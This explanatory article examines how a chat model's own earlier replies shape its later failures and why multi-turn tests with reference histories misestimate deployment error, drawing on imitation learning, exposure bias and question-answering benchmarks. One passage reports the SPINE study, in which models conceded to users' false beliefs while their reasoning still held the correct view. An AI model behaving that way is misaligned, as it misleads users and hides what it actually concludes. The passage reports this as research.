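# How a chat model's own earlier replies can cause later failures, and what this means for testing

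## What a chat model reads in a test and what it reads in use

A chat model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a language model (a program that predicts text) trained to reply to messages in a conversation. Each turn of the conversation consists of a user message and the model's reply. From the second turn on, the model's input includes its own earlier replies, so a mistake in one reply becomes part of the input for the next. Developers and outside researchers estimate how often a model fails by giving it test conversations and scoring its replies. Many of these test conversations contain no earlier replies, or contain replies that the model didn't write. The model may therefore fail more or less often in the test than it does with real users, even if every reply is scored correctly.

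### How a transcript becomes input

A chat model has no record of a conversation apart from the transcript. Its parameters, the numbers set in training, don't change during a chat. OpenAI's *conversation state*, a guide for software developers, describes each request to a model as independent and stateless, so to get a second turn, a program has to append the model's first output to its next request. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes the same arrangement for Claude. Anthropic also offers threads, in beta, that store the conversation between requests, but these change only where the transcript is stored, and the model still depends on it.

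Software then converts the messages into a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, part of the documentation of a library for running language models, describes how the library does this. It starts with a list of messages, each labeled with its speaker. In the converted sequence, special markers show where each message begins and ends. In many formats, a last marker opens the assistant's reply, and the model continues from there. Without that marker, the model may continue the user's message instead.

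The chat format does not record who wrote an assistant message. Anthropic tells developers that earlier assistant turns need not come from Claude. A test designer can put an expert's answer, an older model's answer or a deliberately bad one under the assistant's label, and the model receives it in the same form as its own replies. Researchers can therefore change who wrote the earlier replies while keeping everything else the same. This also makes it easy to build a test from transcripts that the tested model would rarely or never have produced.

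### The two averages

Write u_1 for the user's first message, a_1 for the model's reply, and so on. The history at turn t is everything that stands before the reply under judgement:

h_t = (u_1, a_1, u_2, a_2, …, u_t)

The model acts as a policy, a rule that gives the probability π(a_t | h_t) of each possible reply to each possible history. Users have their own habits, which U(u_{t+1} | h_t, a_t) describes: the probability of the next message given all that went before. The probability that a conversation arrives at a particular history at turn 3 is then

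U(u_1) × π(a_1 | h_1) × U(u_2 | h_1, a_1) × π(a_2 | h_2) × U(u_3 | h_2, a_2)

These probabilities, over all possible histories, form the history distribution, which the model and its users produce jointly. The policy π occurs twice in the product by turn 3 and nine times by turn 10, so changing the model changes the distribution even if the users behave exactly as before. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this distribution with the histories in a fixed log of conversations, which some other policy helped to produce.

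Now let e(h) be the probability that the model's reply to history h is unacceptable. A test score estimates the average of e(h) over the histories in the test. The failure rate in deployment is the average of e(h) over the histories that the model itself helps to produce. The model is the same in both cases, and so is e. The difference between the two rates is

Σ_h [d_use(h) − d_test(h)] × e(h)

where d_use and d_test give the frequency of each history in use and in the test. This can differ from zero when the scorers have judged every single reply correctly. But it takes two things to make it large. The test histories have to differ from those in use, and the model has to fail more often on some of the histories concerned than on others. A model that does equally well after a good reply and after a bad one would get the same score either way.

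An invented conversation shows the mechanism. The owner of a small firm asks a model when payment is due on an invoice dated 03/04 with thirty-day terms. The model reads the date in the American order, as 4 March, and answers 3 April. The owner then mentions that both firms are in Leeds and asks for a short note telling the customer the due date. In Leeds, 03/04 means 3 April, so payment is due on 3 May, but the note gives 3 April again. In the third message, the owner writes that it is now 20 April and no money has come, and asks whether to charge interest. With the wrong due date twice in its own replies, the model answers yes, the payment is seventeen days late.

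With the owner's three messages unchanged and the first two replies corrected, the model correctly replies to the third message that thirteen days remain. A test that uses this corrected history rightly records a success at turn 3. The correct answer to the third message is the same in both versions, and only the input differs. Statisticians call this mismatch covariate shift.

Suppose the model misreads the date in 5% of such conversations. At turn 3, it fails in 2% of cases after correct replies and in 60% after a misreading. The test with corrected histories gives a failure rate of 2% at turn 3, but the rate in use is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 60%, or 4.9%. If the model failed in only 4% of cases after a misreading, the rate in use would be 2.1%, and the test's figure would be close enough. Scoring turn 1 as well would show how often the model misreads the date, but not how much those misreadings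 raise the failure rate at turn 3.

### Where the history in a test comes from

*Beyond Single-Turn* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of work on multi-turn conversation, divides tests by whether the model's reply can affect what comes next. In static evaluation, the test supplies a fixed set of histories, each with a target, and the model's reply does not affect later messages. In interactive evaluation, the next message depends on the reply, and the scorer judges the whole conversation.

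That division concerns the user's side, and it leaves open who wrote the assistant's side. The survey counts the family of tests around MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn dialogues, as largely static, since the second question is fixed in advance. Yet a model taking MT-Bench answers that second question with its own first answer in view. For the effect of a model's own replies, the author of those replies matters at least as much as the freedom of the user. The possible sources of a test history are these:

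| Source of the history | Who writes the earlier replies | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| None: a single human-written prompt | Nobody | Any effect of earlier turns |
| Reference history | People or the dataset; the replies are correct | The model's own mistakes and its recovery from them |
| Other-model history | A different model, often an earlier version | Mistakes peculiar to the tested model |
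| Self-generated history, scripted user | The tested model | The user's reaction to what the model wrote |
| Self-generated history, simulated user | The tested model | Whatever real people do that the simulator does not |
| Self-generated history, live users | The tested model | People unlike the participants, and an identical rerun for the next model |

Scripted user messages may also not fit what the system under test has just said, a problem that Cheng, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is MultiWOZ a Solved Task?*, called policy mismatch. In one of their examples, the original system asks a diner about price, and the diner replies that expensive would be great. The system under test asks about the part of town instead, and gets the same reply. One booking system reached the user's goal in 85.4% of dialogues with scripted messages and in 91.0% with a user simulator, a model that plays the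 user. A mismatched history can therefore also make a system look worse than it is, although some of that gain may be due to an accommodating simulator.

Some test designers avoid this problem by writing both sides of the conversation in advance. *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025), a test of spoken dialogue systems, supplies the full conversation and scores only the reply to the last message. Its stated reasons are that scripted follow-ups stop making sense once a model departs from the expected answer, and that a fixed history gives every model the same context. This makes the comparison fair in that respect, but the test no longer includes the model's own earlier replies.

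Testing with a user simulator puts the model's own replies back in the conversation but introduces error in the user's turns. In the product above, π is correct but U is wrong. Wang and colleagues separate the shift that comes from histories the policy did not produce from the shift that comes from unrealistic users. Their example of unrealistic behavior is a simulated user who praises a badly flawed edit that a real person would have sent back.

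### Other reasons why long conversations go wrong

A model can do worse late in a conversation even if it made no earlier mistakes, because length alone hurts performance. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, put irrelevant text between the facts of a problem and the question about it. With inputs of 30,000 tokens, the small model Llama-3.1-8B could still recite 970 of 1,000 exam problems word for word, but its accuracy in solving them fell by 24.2%. Accuracy also fell when blank space replaced the irrelevant text.

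Newer models that reason at length before answering show a related effect. *Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) placed one unrelated problem earlier in the chat. Gemini 3 Flash Preview then wrote 74% less reasoning on a set of hard science questions, though its accuracy fell only from 89.6% to 88.7%. Kimi K2 Thinking's accuracy fell from 81.6% to 73.2%.

To separate the effect of length from that of content, an experimenter has to change the content of the earlier replies but keep their length the same. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, replaced each of a model's replies with the word "Acknowledged", and in a second version repeated the word to match the original reply's length. Over 264 conversations, the average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 0.069 with the short filler and by 0.068 with the long one, so in that sample the benefit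 did not come from a shorter input.

Users who reveal their needs bit by bit are another cause. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, cut complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one per turn. Average performance fell from 90% to 65%. In one task the user asks how long a boy needs to make enough snowballs, and only in the last piece adds that some of them melt. Until then no reply can be right, whoever wrote the previous ones. In practice this cause is hard to separate from the effect of the model's own earlier replies, because the models tended to guess at the missing details early and rely on those guesses afterwards.

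*TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark in which a simulated user changes and extends its requests. It took scenarios that models had consistently failed and put everything in each one into a single prompt, and models then passed a substantial share of them. But the single prompt removes both the slow disclosure and the model's earlier replies, so either could account for the improvement.

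Users may also press a model to agree with them. In *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a simulated user defended a false belief for up to 25 turns, fitting its arguments to the model's last reply. GPT-5.6 Terra had endorsed the false belief in 25% of conversations by turn 5 and in 65% by turn 25; for Gemini 3.1 Pro the figures were 51% and 97%. Here the misleading text comes from the user. Where the researchers could inspect a model's reasoning, it still contained the correct position in 50% to 89% of the analysed cases when the reply conceded. In the invoice example, by contrast, the model has the wrong date and works from it. But each partial concession also stays in the transcript. To measure what these concessions add to the effect of the user's pressure, one would have to keep that pressure fixed and rewrite the model's replies.

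### Why the difference could be small

The claim about the two averages is empirical. Wang and colleagues prove that the loss from the wrong histories can grow with the square of the number of turns, but that is an upper limit. The loss may be smaller if the user or the model corrects the first mistake.

Whether a model passes a given scenario can depend heavily on whose earlier replies it is given, even when the average pass rate hardly changes. Chen and colleagues picked scenarios in which one model had passed and another had failed, then gave the failing model the passing model's entire conversation up to the final reply. The failing model now passed in 62.5% of these cases. When a passing model was given a failing model's conversation, it failed in 60.4%. Verdicts never changed when models were given their own conversation from an earlier run. Ordinary scenarios would show fewer reversals,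 because these pairs were chosen for their opposite verdicts. On 200 matched cases, the pass rate was 32.5% with a fixed history and 36.5% in live exchange with the simulator.

The quality of the borrowed replies also affects a model's scores. Zhu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Borrowed Histories*, took five real role-playing conversations, kept the users' messages and rewrote the character's replies. Four models then continued the conversations. The effects were modest: better replies in the history raised the models' scores by about 0.21 on a five-point scale, and worse ones lowered them by about 0.13.

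How much a model's own earlier replies affect its score also depends on the task. *Hy-MultiTurn* (Ye, Tao and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese benchmark of long dialogues, tested 17 model configurations with different versions of the assistant's earlier replies. On tasks in which the user keeps revising a plan, they averaged 61.3 out of 100 with their own replies, 75.4 with replies by GPT-5.5, and 75.1 with the assistant's side left empty. The researchers attribute the lower score to the models' own summaries, which kept repeating outdated values. The gap varied between models. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 87.8 with its own replies and 88.0 with GPT-5.5's, while Kimi K2.5 in its reasoning mode scored 43.0 and 73.0.

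Results differed on other tasks. When success depended on a casual early remark, such as a mention of a cat long before a request for house plants, models averaged 44.3 with their own earlier replies in the history, 53.4 with GPT-5.5's replies and 41.2 with the replies deleted. GPT-5.5's replies helped by restating the remark as a requirement, and deleting the replies gained nothing. When the right response was to hold back from an action that nobody had authorised, the averages were 56.5, 55.8 and 57.3, in the same order. Each model was run only once, so differences of a point or two mean little. A test with GPT-5.5's replies in the history would have given nearly the right average on the unauthorised actions, but an average 14 points too high on the revised plans.

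## How small errors compound: imitation learning and text generation

Before chat models existed, researchers in imitation learning had studied systems whose mistakes affect their later inputs. In this field, a program learns a task by copying an expert. For example, it might learn to drive from recordings that pair the view from the car at each moment with a human driver's steering. The program learns to predict the steering from the view. This method, called behavior cloning, treats driving as an ordinary prediction problem, which assumes that the program will see the same kinds of examples in use as in training.

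That assumption fails once the program drives, because its steering determines what it sees next. A good driver stays near the middle of the lane, so the recordings contain few views from the edge of the road. If the program drifts toward the edge, it sees views unlike those in its training data and is more likely to steer wrongly again. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that when errors compound in this way, the bound on the damage grows with the square of the length of the task.

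### Why the cost can grow with the square of the length

Suppose the drive lasts T steps and each step has a cost between 0 and 1, for instance 1 if a wheel is off the road. Let ε be the program's error rate on the expert's states, which is the probability, averaged over the steps of an expert's drive, that the program would choose a different action from the expert. A developer can measure ε by replaying the recordings, but the important quantity in use is the extra cost when the program itself is driving.

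Imagine the expert and the program setting off from the same place in identical traffic. As long as the program has chosen the expert's action at every step, the two cars are in the same state. The program's first departure from the expert must therefore happen in a state on the expert's own path, where its average error rate is ε. The probability of a departure somewhere in the drive is at most the sum of the probabilities at each step, which is Tε. After that, ε gives no information about the program's behavior, because it describes only the expert's states. In the worst case, every remaining step costs 1, and there are at most T of them. The expected extra cost is therefore at most

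Tε × T = T²ε

The first T is the number of steps at which the program can go wrong, and the second is the number of steps that one error can spoil. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) proves a general form of the central step, that the loss is at most the range of the total reward times the probability that the program departs from the expert anywhere along the expert's path. If the error rate is the same at every step, a slightly more precise count gives about half of T²ε, because an error halfway through the drive can spoil only the second half.

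Some tasks really do produce quadratic growth. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example that Kääriäinen constructed in 2006, in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. It errs at rate ε when it receives the correct previous item. When it receives its own previous output, the expected number of mistakes over T items is

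T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)) / (4ε) + 1/2

With ε = 1% and T = 20, this comes to 1.86 mistakes. With correct inputs the program would make 0.2.

### DAgger: labels for the learner's own states

More recordings of good driving don't help much with this problem, because they don't show how to get back from the edge of the road. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's method, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), gets that information from the expert. In the first round, the expert drives and the program trains on the recording. In the next round, the program drives, and the expert labels each state it reaches with the action the expert would have taken there. The developer adds these labeled states to the earlier data, trains a new program on all of it and repeats the process. The developer finally keeps the program that does best in validation.

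In the guarantee for such a program, ε is the program's error rate in the states it reaches itself. If one wrong action can add at most u to the total cost when the expert takes over immediately afterwards, the extra cost over T steps is at most uTε. This follows from comparing a drive in which the program steers for the first ten steps and the expert for the rest with one in which the expert takes over after nine. The two differ only in who chooses the action at step ten, in a state the program reached by its own driving. Their expected costs therefore differ by at most u times the probability that the program chooses wrongly there. Adding up these differences for all T steps gives the difference in expected cost between a drive entirely by the expert and one entirely by the program.

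If the expert can bring the car back into its lane within a few steps, u is a small constant and the cost grows in proportion to T. But if one wrong turn sends the car over a cliff, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than the one for behavior cloning.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, using a floating track that the kart can fall off. A human player supplied the correct steering. The program steered five times a second from a screen image reduced to 25 by 19 pixels, and each round of training added one lap, or about 1,000 data points. Behavior cloning did not improve as the player drove more laps, because the laps were nearly alike and contained few recoveries. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after fifteen. With an earlier method by Ross and Bagnell, which gradually shifts control from the expert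 to the learned program, the kart still fell about twice per lap after twenty rounds.

In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program with access to the game's internal state. It always jumped some distance before an obstacle, so its recordings did not show what to do right in front of one. The program trained on them by behavior cloning often left Mario stuck there. DAgger added those positions to the training data, and the program it trained moved Mario about 3,000 units per stage, out of a possible 4,200 to 4,300.

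A third task, reading handwritten words letter by letter, is closer to text generation. A program that read each letter separately got 82% of them right. Adding the previous letter to the input raised this to 83.6% when that letter was always correct in training, and to 85.5% with DAgger. The gain was small, and the program's own output was only a small part of its input, which consisted of the previous letter and the image of the current one.

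### A conversation with two states

The same reasoning can be applied to a conversation by dividing its turns into good ones, with an acceptable reply, and bad ones. Suppose that after a good turn the model's next reply is bad with probability ε, and that after a bad turn its next reply is acceptable with probability r, the recovery rate. In the invoice example, where the model failed in 60% of cases after misreading the date, r was 0.4. If p_t is the probability that turn t is bad, then

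p_t = (1 − p_(t−1)) × ε + p_(t−1) × (1 − r)

with p_0 = 0, since nothing has gone wrong before the first turn. In a long conversation, p_t settles at the level where moves from good to bad balance moves from bad to good, so that (1 − p) × ε = p × r. The long-run share of bad turns is therefore ε/(ε + r).

Take ε = 1% and a conversation of 20 turns. A test that supplies a correct history before every reply gives an error rate of 1%, which suggests 20 × 1% = 0.2 bad turns per conversation. The actual figure depends on r:

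| Recovery rate r | Bad turns expected in 20 | Probability that turn 20 is bad | Long-run share of bad turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (never recovers) | 1.97 | 18.2% | 100% |
| 0.05 | 1.48 | 11.8% | 16.7% |
| 0.5 | 0.37 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 0.99 | 0.20 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

The test with correct histories gives the right total only in the last row, where a bad reply has no effect on the next one. A model that never recovers has about ten times as many bad turns as estimated from the test. Kääriäinen's formula is the case r = ε, in which the program returns to correct outputs only by making a second mistake that cancels the first.

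With recovery, the number of bad turns rises roughly with the square of the conversation's length only while the conversation is short compared with 1/r turns. In much longer conversations, it rises in proportion to length, at 1/(ε + r) times the rate found with correct histories, which is about twice for r = 0.5 and seventeen times for r = 0.05. A short test can miss most of this increase, since with r = 0.05 only 4.4% of replies are bad at turn 5.

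Reference histories contain no model errors, so a test built on them cannot measure r, however many it uses. Two models with ε = 1% and recovery rates of 0.5 and 0.05 would get the same score on such a test, although the second would have four times as many bad turns over 20 turns. Self-generated histories contain the model's errors, but only as often as the model makes them. With ε = 1% and r = 0.5, a hundred conversations of 20 turns would contain about 35 bad turns that are followed by another turn. An estimate of r from these would have a standard error of about 8 percentage points.

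The two-state model is a simplification. Recovery may be harder after three bad replies than after one, and it is easier after a trivial slip than after a wrong figure that later answers depend on. r is then an average over different situations, and it can change during the conversation.

### Exposure bias in text generation

A language model also builds its own input when it generates text, because each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next. In training, however, it usually predicts each next token of a human-written text from the correct tokens before it, a procedure called teacher forcing. Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022) show in *Why Exposure Bias Matters* that teacher forcing is behavior cloning with a particular loss function: the text so far is the state, the next token is the action, and the human writers are the experts.

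Two papers from 2015 made this mismatch a research topic. Bengio and colleagues proposed scheduled sampling, which replaces a growing share of the correct tokens in the training input with the model's own as training goes on. Unlike DAgger, it keeps the next token of the original text as the target instead of having an expert choose what should follow the altered text. Ranzato and colleagues defined exposure bias as the mismatch between training on human-written context and generating from the model's own, and suggested that errors would accumulate as a result. They proposed training on whole generated sequences with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to a score for its output. Many other replacements for teacher forcing followed, but teacher forcing remained the standard method, and several comparisons found that the new methods produced no better text.

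In *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (2019), He, Zhang and colleagues directly measured how much a model's own text affects the quality of what it writes next. They gave a model trained on Wikipedia the first 20 tokens of an article, followed by a prefix of up to 60 tokens that was either the article's real continuation or one the model had written. The model then wrote 20 more tokens. If its own text was harmful input, these new tokens should have been worse after the model's prefix than after the real one, and the gap should have widened as the prefix grew longer.

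The difference was about 1% on automatic measures of quality and diversity, and it did not grow with longer prefixes. On a scale from 0 to 5, human raters scored quality 0.02 to 0.04 points higher after real prefixes, and consistency with the preceding text 0.11 to 0.13 points higher. The consistency comparison is somewhat unfair to the model, since slightly incoherent text is harder to continue consistently.

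These automatic measures ignore whether a continuation fits its own prefix, so He and colleagues also compared the model's probabilities for the next token with the true ones. Because nobody knows the true probabilities for human writing, they used a large language model as the source of the text and trained a smaller one on its output. The small model's predictions were typically 1% to 2% further from the true probabilities after its own prefixes than after the source's, and almost 90% further after prefixes with their words shuffled. The measure could therefore detect damage when the prefix was bad enough.

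Models also recovered from damaged input. When a model started from a shuffled prefix, the loss in quality shrank if it wrote for a while before its text was scored. The final version of the paper, *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2021), calls this ability self-recovery. The researchers also argued that the effect of exposure bias should be small because a model tends to write what was common in its training data, and it predicts best after such text. They acknowledged that their measures would show no exposure bias in a model that ignored all the previous words, even though it would write badly.

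Arora and colleagues reached a different conclusion by following errors over longer texts. They gave GPT-2, a language model from 2019, 20,000 prompts of 50 tokens each and had it continue each one to a total of 512 tokens. In place of a human expert, they used a version of GPT-2 trained further on Wikipedia text. At each step, they measured how far GPT-2's probabilities for the next token were from the expert's, and they added up these differences over the text GPT-2 wrote. They then compared this total with the total expected if GPT-2 did as well on its own text as on human text.

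The accumulated error grew faster than text length, at a rate the paper describes as near-quadratic. Its size depended on how GPT-2 chose the next token. When the model always took the most probable token, the total error was 61% higher than expected without accumulation. The excess was 70% with beam search, which keeps several likely continuations in play, and 39% with random sampling at the model's own probabilities. Sampling that gave unlikely tokens more weight reduced the excess to 25%.

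In the worst case, the total error over 512 tokens would be about 512 times the total without accumulation, but the largest total in these tests was only 1.7 times that amount. The curve has the shape of compounding error, but most of the total would be expected without compounding. The result also depends on the stand-in expert, which learned from human text and may predict poorly after the repetitive passages that GPT-2 produced.

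The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. He et al. mostly sampled at random, with prefixes of 20 to 60 tokens, and found similar results at 80 and 100. Arora et al. found the largest excesses when the model always chose likely tokens, over much longer texts. This produces loops that people rarely write. One continuation repeated again and again that the British and the Americans had broken a blockade on 23 December. In such a loop, the argument that models write what they know well no longer holds. Even with random sampling, though, Arora et al. found a much larger effect than He et al. did. Their loss function also increases without limit when a model gives almost no probability to a likely word, so rare, severe errors affect it more than they affect bounded measures.

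Perplexity, the standard score for language models, measures how well a model predicts the next token of human-written text, with lower scores being better. It therefore averages over human-written contexts, as a test with reference histories does. Arora and colleagues' most important finding for testing is that the logarithm of perplexity correlated almost perfectly with the average error on human contexts (0.9997) but much less with the average error on the model's own contexts (0.40). Changing how tokens are chosen doesn't affect perplexity, because the model's probabilities stay the same. Yet the rate of repeated four-token phrases fell from 0.90 when the model always used the most probable token to 0.16 with the most random sampling, compared with 0.03 in human text.

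### When the quadratic cost disappears

Newer theory has shown that behavior cloning can do much better than the quadratic bound implies. The older analysis measured how often the program's action differed from the expert's at a single step. With n recordings, this error rate falls to about 1/n, times a factor for the number of policies under consideration. Multiplying the rate by T² gave the quadratic bound. Foster and colleagues instead analyzed training with the logarithmic loss, which language models also use. Minimizing this loss means choosing the policy that makes the complete recordings most probable, so it controls errors over whole drives.

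Suppose that training chooses from a finite set of |Π| policies, that the expert's policy is one of them, and that the expert always does the same thing in the same state. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learned policy's loss compared with the expert is at most

8R × log(2|Π|/δ) / n

where R is the largest possible total reward. The length T does not appear separately. If every step can earn up to 1, then R = T and the loss grows in proportion to length. If only the final outcome counts, R stays fixed, and the loss need not grow with length at all. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, with rewards scaled so that the total did not depend on length, longer tasks were no harder to imitate. Small experiments with text generation mostly agreed, although the results were less clear.

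The result depends on using one policy throughout the task, as language models do. Using a separate policy for every step can bring back the quadratic growth. If the expert chooses among several actions at random and every step counts, the number of recordings needed can also grow with T² for any method, including those that consult the expert during training. For a fixed expert and one shared policy, Foster and colleagues prove that consulting the expert, as DAgger does, cannot improve on the new bound in general. It may still help with particular tasks or sets of policies, and they note that the benefits seen in practice may be real.

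The new result is consistent with the T²ε bound because it addresses a different question. It gives an amount of training data that is enough to make departures from the expert rare over a whole drive, whereas a tester starts with a finished model and a measured ε. If 1% of that model's replies are bad after correct histories, every row of the two-state table is still possible under the theorem. But the theorem suggests a more informative measurement than the average error per step: the share of complete expert drives on which the program would depart from the expert at least once.

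The assumption that training can find a perfect copy of the expert also matters. A model of limited size may be unable to reproduce the distribution of all human text, and a small model may be unable to reproduce that of a large one. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies this case, in which no available policy matches the expert. It measures the squared Hellinger distance between the model's and the target's probability distributions over complete sequences. In some problems, the best available model is at a small distance m from the target, but next-token training on sequences of T tokens returns a model at a distance of roughly m × T, up to the maximum possible distance, even with unlimited data. Every objective that adds up a loss for each token has this weakness in the worst case, including those used in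 methods like DAgger. A known statistical method avoids it but requires too much computation to be practical.

Whether errors grow with length can also depend on how one measures them. In *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL*, Xu, Yuan and Zhan (2026) used the Kullback–Leibler divergence between whole sequences, which training with the logarithmic loss minimizes. By that measure, length does not multiply the error that comes from having no perfect model among the candidates. But the error from limited training data grows in proportion to length, and they prove that no method can avoid this.

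This is less reassuring about self-generated histories than it may seem. The divergence is a sum over tokens, and each term is an average over prefixes from the original data, as in perplexity. Any guarantee it gives about what the model writes from its own prefixes depends on the square root of that sum. A divergence of 0.0001 per token adds up to 0.1 over 1,000 tokens, and the standard inequality then allows a loss of up to √(0.1/2), or 22% of the full range of any quality score.

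### From tokens to whole conversations

In a conversation, each step is a whole reply, and the user writes part of each new state. Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regressing the Relative Future*, describe how the mismatch enters the training of chat models. After learning to predict text, these models usually go through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains them toward replies that people prefer. A common way to apply this to conversations is to take a stored dialogue, treat everything before the last reply as a fixed prompt and train the model only on writing that reply. The model may write the candidate replies itself, but some other policy wrote the assistant's earlier turns. Gao and colleagues call this mismatch covariate shift and compare it to the problem with behavior cloning.

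Their method, REFUEL, has the current model hold conversations with a simulated user, played by Llama-3.1-70B. REFUEL picks a turn at random, has the model write two different replies to the same history, and continues both conversations to the end. A separate reward model scores each complete conversation. Training then adjusts the model so that its preference between the two replies reflects the difference between the two scores. After every round, the updated model produces new conversations, so the training histories change as the model does.

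The researchers used GPT-4 to compare each trained model's replies with those of the original Llama-3-8B. At later turns, where a mismatch in the histories should matter most, REFUEL did better than the methods with single-turn objectives. In long dialogues, the 8-billion-parameter model trained with REFUEL also outperformed the 70-billion-parameter Llama. But besides changing the source of the histories, REFUEL rewards a reply for its effect on the rest of the conversation, which could produce the same pattern. The tests also used a simulated user, so they don't show how much of the gain would carry over to people.

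*TRACE* (Li, Li et al., 2026) formalizes the problem for safety. It defines trajectory risk as the expected number of unsafe replies in a conversation of T turns, where the model itself helps produce the histories. It then proves that two models can have exactly the same loss on a fixed set of training prompts while their trajectory risks differ by T, the largest possible difference. For example, suppose two models behave identically on every prompt in the set. In a conversation whose histories are all absent from the set, from the first message on, one model could still reply safely at every turn and the other unsafely at every turn. Their losses would be equal because the loss depends only on how they respond to the prompts in the set.

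This shows only what is possible, and models that behave alike on thousands of prompts will usually behave alike elsewhere too. Using a score on fixed prompts to limit trajectory risk requires an assumption about how behavior carries over to new histories. In the second part of the proposition, if the probability of a first unsafe reply is at least p at every turn, then the probability of at least one in T turns is at least 1 − (1 − p)^T. For p = 1% and 20 turns, this is 18%, even without any compounding. A low failure rate per reply can therefore mean a substantial rate per conversation, and compounding determines how many further failures follow the first.

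### How far the analogy with driving holds

Unlike a driver alone on a road, a chat model has users who can point out its mistakes, so r in the two-state model depends on both the model and its users. Suppose the model recovers from a bad reply with probability 0.05 when no user objects. If users object to 40% of bad replies and the model corrects itself in 90% of those cases, the recovery rate rises to 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.39, and the long-run share of bad turns falls from 17% to 2.5%. This improvement depends on users noticing the error, and people often ask about things they cannot check. The owner in the invoice example did not know the due date and based the next question on the wrong date.

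The derivation of T²ε also counts every departure from the expert as an error. That is reasonable for a driver on a narrow track, but in conversation many different replies are acceptable, and a model's wording will almost certainly differ from a reference reply by the second turn. If every difference counts as an error, ε is close to 1 and the bound is useless. If only unacceptable replies count, ε is meaningful, but the step that placed both cars in the same state no longer works, because a history of acceptable replies by the model still differs from the reference history, and the model may fail more or less often after it. He and colleagues' results suggest that ordinary differences of this kind do little harm, at least for short passages of general text.

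Chat models are also trained more on their own outputs than the programs in the driving experiments were. During reinforcement learning, a model continues from tokens it has generated itself, which should reduce exposure bias within a reply. This does not necessarily help with mistakes in earlier turns, because in the common procedure that Gao and colleagues describe, the model generates only the last reply and the history comes from a stored dialogue. A model trained this way may recover well from a false start within a reply but have had little training in correcting an answer it gave three turns ago. Training on complete conversations that the model generated itself gives it practice at this, provided that the reward favors correcting an earlier mistake over agreeing with it.

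Recovery may be harder in conversation than in driving. A car that has returned to the middle of its lane is in the same position as one that never left it, but a bad reply stays in the transcript after the model corrects it, and the next reply depends on both versions. The correction may keep the model from repeating the error, or the error may reappear several turns later. The two-state model leaves out this difference, because it uses the same ε for a conversation that has recovered as for one that never went wrong.

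## Question-answering dialogues scored with human or model answers in the history

The first clear measurements of this effect came in 2020 and 2021, from research on conversational question answering. In this task, a program answers a series of questions about a passage of text, and later questions often depend on earlier answers. The programs tested were far smaller than today's chat models, and most could only copy a stretch of words from the passage. But every question came with a recorded correct answer, so researchers could put either the correct answers or the program's own into the conversation history and compare the scores.

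### Two collections of recorded conversations

*CoQA* (Reddy, Chen and Manning, 2018) contains 127,000 questions and answers from about 8,000 conversations, averaging 15 turns each. In each conversation, two online workers read the same passage, and one asked questions while the other answered. In one about a grandmother's birthday, the questioner asks whether she planned to have any visitors, then asks "How many?" and "Who?" Nobody could answer those last two questions without the earlier turns.

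The usual score in this field is F1, which measures the overlap between the words of an answer and those of a reference answer. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the answer's words that occur in the reference) and recall (the share of the reference's words that occur in the answer). Articles don't count, so if the reference is "a bear" and the program answers "a small brown bear", precision is 1/3, recall is 1 and F1 is 50 out of 100. People given 300 questions of one or two words by Reddy and colleagues scored 19.9 with no earlier turns, 79.8 with the previous turn and 86.4 with the whole conversation.

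*QuAC* (Choi, He and colleagues, 2018) contains about 98,000 questions, collected in a setting closer to how people use a chat model. A "student" saw only the introduction to a Wikipedia article and the heading of one section, and asked a "teacher" about the section's contents. The teacher either copied an answer of up to 30 tokens from the section or, for 20.2% of the questions, replied that it contained no answer. Because students could not see the section, they often asked about what the teacher had just told them.

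For both datasets, standard scoring uses reference histories, which here contain the recorded questions and the human's answers. Reddy and colleagues give a practical reason for this when they describe collecting extra answers from people. In one conversation about an election, the questioner asks who a candidate's opponent is, learns that it is Ken Cuccinelli, and asks which party he belongs to. If the answer had been "a Republican candidate", the questioner would not have asked that follow-up. To keep the conversations coherent, Reddy and colleagues showed each new answerer the original answer after every question. In a pilot, this raised the human F1 score by 5.4%. They then gave the programs the original answers too.

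Choi and colleagues found that their best program did worse on later turns even with correct answers in its history, while agreement among people stayed level. Later questions were more often unanswerable and tended to be more specific. A decline from turn to turn is therefore not evidence of compounding errors.

### Scores with the program's own answers

*Do not let the history haunt you* (Mandya, O'Neill and colleagues, 2020) tested SDNet, a model trained with correct answers in its history, on CoQA. Its F1 was 76.0 when the history contained correct answers and 71.6 when it contained the model's own. The score fell on all five kinds of text tested, least on Wikipedia articles (3.3 points) and most on news (5.2 points).

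One of their examples concerns a girl and her dog who come across something in the woods. Asked about the dog's feelings, SDNet answered "little", but the correct answer was that the dog was acting very interested. The next question was "How did he feel?" SDNet replied that the dog was acting very interested when its history contained the correct answer, but with "little" there instead, it replied that he was thinking of turning back, which describes the girl in the story. The first error caused the second, but the correct history was also unusually helpful because it contained the answer to the new question almost word for word.

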